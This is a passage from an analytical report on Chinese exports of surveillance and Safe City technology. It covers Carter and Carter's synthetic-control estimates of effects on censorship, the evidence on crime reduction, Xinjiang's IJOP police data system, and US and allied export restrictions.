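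Carter and Carter tried to measure the effect of the exports with a method called synthetic control. They used countries that bought nothing to estimate what would have happened in a buyer country without the purchase.

In a hypothetical example, a country rates 3 out of 10 for internet censorship in the years before it buys Huawei equipment in 2010. Two other countries that never buy any rate 2 and 4 over the same years, so their average matches the buyer's rating. By 2015 the two have risen to 3 and 5, an average of 4, while the buyer has reached 6. The estimated effect of the purchase is the difference, 2 points. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 3, because it would have included the 1-point average rise that also occurred in the countries that didn't buy.

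The study's version is more flexible. It estimates common trends from the countries without Huawei projects, measures how closely each buyer had followed those trends, and projects the buyer's path forward. Carter and Carter required at least five years of data before the purchase and analyzed autocracies and democracies separately. They also adjusted for protests, coups, elections and income. They measured outcomes with expert ratings from V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on many aspects of democracy.

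The estimates below are for projects worth at least $1 million, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the reported standard errors. Positive numbers mean more repression.

| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.40 (0.22 to 0.58) | 0.08 (-0.02 to 0.18) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.63) | -0.13 (-0.39 to 0.14) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.40 (0.07 to 0.72) | 0.20 (-0.06 to 0.47) |
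| Arrests for online content | 0.21 (0.06 to 0.36) | -0.18 (-0.52 to 0.16) |

A Huawei project increased filtering in an autocracy by nearly a fifth of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy, which is about 2.2 points. Carter and Carter estimate that the effects on filtering, shutdowns and monitoring were each 20 to 25 per cent of the gap between the two kinds of regime, and that the effect on arrests was about 10 per cent. These are moderate changes in countries that already censored heavily.

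The paper reports "no clear or consistent" effect in democracies, though filtering there rose by a small but statistically significant amount when the analysis included projects worth as little as $250,000. The contrast between regime types is convincing for filtering and shutdowns, but much less so for social media monitoring, the outcome closest to surveillance, because the two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart. Democracies with weak courts, media and civil society also did worse than other democracies, mainly on shutdowns and monitoring.

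V-Dem's experts might have assumed that a country with many Chinese projects must be repressive. To test this, Carter and Carter checked whether Chinese aid and weapons had the same apparent effect. Neither did, nor did the general spread of broadband. Freedom House ratings gave results similar to those from V-Dem's.

A harder problem kept the economists from drawing a causal conclusion. Synthetic control can match a buyer's past, but it can't account for a government's new decision to crack down at about the time it orders the equipment. Adjusting for protests and coups helps only if the records of those events reflect that decision. The finding that purchases of surveillance AI cluster in years of unrest makes this a practical concern.

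Even so, it is plausible that the equipment contributed. Huawei's networks generally include devices that inspect and block internet traffic, and a government needs some means of inspecting traffic to filter it. The study is much weaker evidence about Safe Cities, because none of its four outcomes concerns cameras or facial recognition and it can't distinguish a police command centre from a telephone network.

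More repression also doesn't necessarily keep a government in power. Carter and Carter leave open whether Huawei projects reduce protests, coups or the collapse of regimes. Among the autocracies and weak democracies that Beraja and colleagues studied, one of the 21 that imported an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. This hints that the imports help regimes survive, but if the six transitions had been spread at random across the 44 countries, the heavy importers would still have had one or none about one time in nine.

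### Whether Safe Cities reduce crime

Governments usually justify these systems as a way to fight crime. Huawei claimed in one presentation that violent crime had fallen by 15 per cent in an unnamed "XX Safe City" and that "citizen satisfaction" had risen from 60.2 to 98.3 per cent. CSIS could not check these figures because Huawei gave no place, date or source.

Huawei said that crime in the areas of Kenya its systems covered fell by 46 per cent in 2015, the year after installation. But Kenya's police recorded a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, the two cities with the equipment. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the cameras were installed.

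The police figures undermine Huawei's claim but do not prove that the system failed. They cover whole cities, while Huawei's claim covers only the areas with its equipment. Reported crime can also rise because a better emergency service encourages people to call the police. A fair test would compare similar districts with and without cameras over the same years.

The 2026 African study found "no compelling evidence" that surveillance had reduced overall crime or terrorism in any of its 11 countries, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. The 11 governments had spent at least $2 billion on surveillance. Mauritius had spent $456 million of that, or about $360 per inhabitant.

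## What "digital authoritarianism" means and what was argued from Xinjiang

American politicians once expected the internet to weaken authoritarian governments. Bill Clinton compared Chinese attempts to control it to "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall", and in January 2010 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, argued that freer communications would bring more freedom and democracy. "Digital authoritarianism" came to name the opposite expectation, that the technology would strengthen such governments. Freedom House used the phrase in the title of its annual survey of internet freedom, *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (Shahbaz, 2018). In May 2019 the House intelligence committee held a hearing on "China's Digital Authoritarianism". Greitens records that the committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, called the coupling of innovation and authoritarianism "deeply troubling" and said it had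 spread beyond China.

### The definitions

Shahbaz gives no formal definition, but he describes countries moving toward digital authoritarianism as "embracing the Chinese model", meaning heavy censorship combined with automated surveillance, so China is part of what he means by the term. Polyakova and Meserole (2019), in *Exporting digital authoritarianism*, define it as authoritarian regimes' use of digital information technology "to surveil, repress, and manipulate domestic and foreign populations". Their definition doesn't mention China, and much of their paper is about Russia, which mainly exports disinformation techniques. They suggest that Russia's cheaper mix of harsh laws and pressure on internet companies may be easier for other governments to copy.

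Digital repression is broader in one respect, because any government can practise it. Feldstein defines it as the use of information and communications technology to watch, intimidate, coerce or harass opponents, in order to punish them and deter challenges to the state. That definition could include the Baltimore police's use of facial recognition to monitor and arrest protesters, although few people would call the United States a digital autocracy for that.

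It doesn't require advanced technology either. An excerpt from Feldstein's *The Rise of Digital Repression* (2021) describes royalist groups in Thailand that post on Facebook the profiles of people they accuse of insulting the monarchy, so that others can bully them. The groups also report suspects to the police.

Feldstein's example of Marseille shows that the supplier's nationality does not reliably predict whether the term applies. In 2016 Marseille began a project with the Chinese company ZTE called the "Big Data of Public Tranquility", with an operations centre and nearly a thousand cameras, a number the city planned to double by 2020. Feldstein wrote in 2022 that the city would also add software for predicting crime. Marseille meets neither definition of digital authoritarianism, since it has not adopted Chinese censorship and France is a democracy. Yet the project helped to put France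 on Feldstein's list of countries with Chinese systems, so the list's length can't measure the spread of digital authoritarianism.

Saudi Arabia meets Polyakova and Meserole's definition of digital authoritarianism, and Feldstein names it with China and Russia as an autocracy that uses AI for mass surveillance. But Huawei, which supplies its Safe City systems, is only one of its foreign suppliers. It also has cameras from Japan's NEC, cloud services from Google and Microsoft, and equipment from Britain's BAE for intercepting internet traffic. The interception equipment is probably at least as useful for finding dissidents as cameras are, and the kingdom would still be a digital autocracy if Huawei left.

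Selling a product also differs from exporting a model, which would mean passing on laws, police methods and institutions. The best evidence that China exports a model concerns legislation. Vietnamese officials attended a Chinese training course in April 2017, and the following year Vietnam introduced a cybersecurity law that Shahbaz says closely mimics China's. Weiss (2020), in *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism*, cites a similar law that Tanzania passed in 2015. Both governments copied China, but a government can do that without any encouragement from Beijing, and Vietnam's Communist Party had its own reasons to want such a law.

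### The argument from Xinjiang

Western writers argued from Xinjiang that AI had made near-total control of a population possible there, that China could sell that capacity, and that Beijing meant to spread it. They concluded that democracies should restrict Chinese suppliers and stay ahead in AI. Polyakova and Meserole make nearly all of this argument. They call Xinjiang an "early glimpse" of what digital authoritarianism might bring, fear that Beijing will sell the technology to "illiberal regimes abroad", and recommend export controls and sanctions. The call to stay ahead in AI comes mostly from later writing on AI policy.

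### What AI contributed to control in Xinjiang

Feldstein gives two reasons to think AI changes what a government can do. It automates tracking that people used to do, which saves money and makes rulers less dependent on security forces that might turn on them. It also covers far more people than human agents could, so citizens never know whether they are being watched.

Xinjiang is poor evidence for the first reason, because software had plainly not replaced the police there. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that workers wired more than 7,000 police outposts, often only a few hundred metres apart. The authorities recruited nearly 100,000 officers to go door to door collecting names, fingerprints and face scans, and the camps needed guards too.

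The software was also crude. Administrators often scored residents out of 100 and took off points for things like growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55, or being Uyghur. Engineers rushed to fix a bug so that the authorities could release hundreds of people whom the system had labelled high-risk. A former police officer found, when he checked people's identity cards, that the cameras had often misidentified them. Officials also set arrest quotas, which gave the police a reason to detain people whether or not the software was right.

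But the software still mattered. The IJOP, Xinjiang's police data system, flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in a single week of 2017, and most of them ended up in detention. Officials deferred to its lists even when they knew the person. When the system flagged Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist, in February 2018 for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan, her boss first assumed it was a mistake, but then he looked her up, saw her name and told her she would end up in the camps. The software seems to have replaced officials' judgement more than their labour, which gave the government frightening power but left it still dependent on people.

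Control was looser in the rest of China. For ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analysed about 76,000 government purchasing notices from 2004 to May 2020. They found officials buying surveillance equipment in at least 998 counties in 2019, a third of the total, but described the result as an "unfinished patchwork". No single database held all the data. When Chongxin county in Gansu province wanted nearly 400 new cameras in 2019, it listed only five as compatible with facial recognition. Local governments also relied on "grid management", in which a paid worker watches a few streets or apartment blocks. A former mayor of Guangzhou thought one worker could learn the basic facts about 200 families in about three months.

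ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* from Batke and Ohlberg's findings says that Xinjiang's surveillance schemes also operate elsewhere in China, and that monitoring in Xinjiang is far more invasive mainly because the authorities target every member of certain ethnic and religious groups. This is a strong objection to treating Xinjiang as the natural result of installing AI. It is a weaker objection to worrying about future AI, because purchasing notices show what officials wanted rather than how well it worked, and because AI has improved enormously since 2020. Current models can take minutes to read and compare records that would have taken Xinjiang's officials weeks.

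### Whether China can sell the capacity

Chinese companies can sell the equipment. Geedge Networks, for example, sold abroad an internet-monitoring tool that it also adapted for Xinjiang. But buyers must supply everything else themselves, from accurate records to trained staff, and that is harder. Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, argues that China's system grew by trial and error over two decades and would be almost impossible to reproduce in another society.

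Early results abroad partly support him. Huawei projected a 15 per cent fall in violent crime in Islamabad. Crime there fell in 2016 but had risen by 33 per cent by the end of 2018, according to a report Gagliardone quotes. People whom Feldstein interviewed in the Philippines called their government's investment in Chinese surveillance technology largely "security theater". However, crime figures measure whether a system helps ordinary policing, and a network that doesn't reduce burglary may still be good enough to follow one opposition leader.

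Even the software can need adapting to the country that buys it. CloudWalk, a Chinese facial recognition company, agreed to build a national system for Zimbabwe in return for biometric data on millions of its citizens, which the company wanted for training its programs to recognise darker-skinned faces. Shahbaz points out that this would make CloudWalk's products more attractive to other foreign autocrats. A sale can therefore help spread surveillance capacity even if the product is inadequate at first.

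Buyers can also change their minds, as Ecuador did. It installed a Chinese monitoring system in 2011, with 4,300 cameras that sent footage to the intelligence services. The system did not prevent voters from bringing in a new administration, which took office in 2017, investigated how its predecessor had abused the system and opened the records to the *New York Times*.

### What Beijing intends

President Xi Jinping said in October 2017 that China's way of governing offered "a new option for other countries" that wanted to develop quickly and stay independent. By then, Chinese officials had begun to teach parts of it. Freedom House found that 36 of the 65 countries it surveyed had sent representatives to Chinese training courses or seminars on new media or information management. A two-week seminar for officials from Belt and Road countries included a visit to a company that sold tools for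 tracking negative public opinion in real time.

A second reason for suspicion is that state loans have paid for Safe Cities on condition that the contractor be Chinese. A third is the Chinese Communist Party's hold over business. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, argues that the Party has turned Huawei, ZTE and Alibaba into proxies for its priorities.

Feldstein went to Thailand and found no sign of a concerted Chinese campaign to sell AI surveillance. An interior ministry official told him that "China hasn't offered any AI" and that "Thais have to ask". Activists as well as officials insisted that "we are not China", which makes the finding more convincing than a government's denial alone would. But Thailand is only one country, and officials who take pride in balancing between great powers are unlikely to say that one of those powers has been directing their purchases.

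Gagliardone reaches a similar conclusion about Africa from Chinese loans. Between 2000 and 2016, China lent African states $6.8 billion for communications, almost half of it to Ethiopia. China mostly lent for what African governments requested, and it lent to more democratic countries such as Ghana as well as to authoritarian ones. He found that Chinese officials consistently avoided presenting their country as a model. Huawei and ZTE, however, advertised Chinese cities as proof of what their systems could do, which suggests that the sales pitch came from companies looking for customers.

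Gagliardone emphasizes the case of Ethiopia. The US National Security Agency trained Ethiopia's intelligence service to tap online communications, and the Ethiopian government bought spyware from European companies, so an Ethiopian agent could in theory have used American training and European software to collect data from a Chinese-built network. Gagliardone also cites the country's political opening under Abiy Ahmed, prime minister since 2018, as evidence that Chinese loans had not entrenched repression. That argument is much weaker now, because Ethiopia later became a customer of Geedge, whose system the government used to detect and respond to unrest.

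The training courses are hard to judge because outsiders rarely learn what happens at them. Weiss cites research by Maria Repnikova, who found that they aim more to show off China's success than to teach foreigners how to copy it. Weiss similarly reads Xi's speech as an attempt to make the world safer for autocracies like his own. On this evidence, Beijing clearly wants to sell technology and gain influence, but the case that it wants other countries to adopt its form of government is much weaker. Its motives may matter less to the people under surveillance because, as Gagliardone notes, loans to governments strengthen them against private companies and civil society, whatever the lender intended.

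### The case for restricting Chinese suppliers

If foreign governments buy surveillance mainly for their own reasons, a policy aimed at Beijing may miss the cause. Jili (2026) argues in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* that governments turn to Chinese products because these seem to offer quick and affordable answers to crime, terrorism and weak policing. After the Islamist group Al-Shabaab killed dozens of people at the Westgate shopping mall in 2013, a Huawei command centre allowed Kenya's government to show a frightened public that it was doing something.

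Jili finds little evidence that surveillance systems have reduced crime or terrorism, and he says the hurried Kenyan loan weakened competition and accountability. He also accepts that a government can buy a system for good reasons and then use it to monitor protests.

His explanation weakens the case for restrictions less than it first seems to. A rich buyer such as Saudi Arabia can switch suppliers. A poorer one may struggle to find another supplier that offers the equipment, installation, training and loan together, so restricting Chinese companies could reduce what it buys even though the demand is its own. The economists also found that only China's exports go disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, which suggests that the supplier makes some difference. But a restriction that leaves a government with the same crime problem and no alternative is likely to cause resentment,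 which is Jili's main complaint about American warnings.

The other complaint is hypocrisy. Jili mentions Pegasus, the phone spyware made by Israel's NSO Group, and the long involvement of Western companies and security agencies in the trade. Kang's investigation is much stronger evidence of hypocrisy, because it concerns China's own police. He concludes that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" the Chinese surveillance state. In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the national police system known as the Golden Shield. In 2019 Dell promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" on its Chinese social media account. Until August 2025 Thermo Fisher's website advertised DNA kits to Chinese police as suitable for "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans".

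The link to the IJOP is even closer. Landasoft, a Chinese company, used to sell IBM's i2 police analysis software, and leaked emails and records show that it copied i2 to make the software behind the IJOP. IBM says that it ended the relationship in 2014, has no record of any sale of i2 to Xinjiang's police and obeyed the law throughout. "Designed" is a fair word for IBM's part, but it is too strong for many of the other companies, because most of the other American products in Kang's account were general-purpose servers, databases and chips.

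For more than a decade, the US Commercial Service, a government agency that promotes exports, matched American security companies with Chinese police buyers, according to Biometric Update.

This history damages American credibility, but it also supports controls on sales to China. Engineers told Kang that Xinjiang's police preferred Chinese hardware but could not replace foreign software. Stricter controls might therefore have hampered the police in the years before the mass detentions. Such controls would do less now, because Chinese companies have since learned to make much of what American companies used to supply.

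### Xinjiang in arguments about AI policy

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US Congress and president, extended the argument from police equipment to AI in general. In 2021 its chair and vice chair called China's domestic use of AI "a chilling precedent for anyone around the world who cherishes individual liberty". They added that China was increasingly using AI for repression abroad too, and that the United States "must win" the competition in AI.

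Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should secure a lead in powerful AI, partly by denying its adversaries advanced chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that China had already used AI surveillance to repress Uyghurs. He also argued that autocrats are limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, and that AI could remove this limit.

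The main objection to using Xinjiang as a precedent is that the authorities there needed an enormous number of police. Amodei's argument avoids this objection because he fears a government that would not need them. But Xinjiang is then evidence of what a government is willing to do rather than what advanced AI makes possible. It also gives little support to the idea that a lead in AI would prevent another such campaign, because much of the IJOP appeared to run on simple rules, which a government could write without the best models or chips.

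In a more recent case, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned the account of a user it thought was probably connected to a Chinese government body. The user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of movements by Uyghurs and others classed as high-risk. The request is evidence that someone wanted such a system, but not that anyone built it. It also suggests that Chinese officials may turn to American AI for surveillance work, much as their predecessors turned to IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Chinese AI companies, so they have a commercial interest in restrictions as well as a political one.

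### Restrictions on Hikvision, Huawei and advanced chips

The United States has restricted Huawei and Hikvision on different grounds. It put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, mainly because of alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran, and Hikvision has been on the list since that October over Xinjiang. In August 2018 the United States had barred federal agencies and contractors from using certain Huawei and ZTE products, and in November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new Huawei telecommunications equipment and Hikvision surveillance equipment for the American market. Australia has kept Huawei out of its 5G phone networks since 2018, and Britain has given its phone companies until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei from theirs. Governments imposed the phone network restrictions chiefly because they feared Chinese spying, not because of how foreign police use cameras.

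In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced semiconductors to China, but Washington has not applied the restrictions consistently. In 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H20 AI chips in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and 20 former officials and security experts protested that the chips would reach the Chinese military and intelligence services. Chinese customers could also rent American chips more powerful than the H20 through cloud services. The Associated Press, in an October 2025 report carried by the Canadian information-rights group FIPA, counted four attempts by US lawmakers since September 2024 to close that loophole.

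Joint action by democracies has been weaker. The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in December 2021, and in March 2023 they and some 20 other governments endorsed a code of conduct. The code commits them to consider human rights when they license exports that a foreign government could use for repression. It is voluntary and applies only to their own exports, so it cannot stop Huawei from selling a command centre to Kenya or Serbia.
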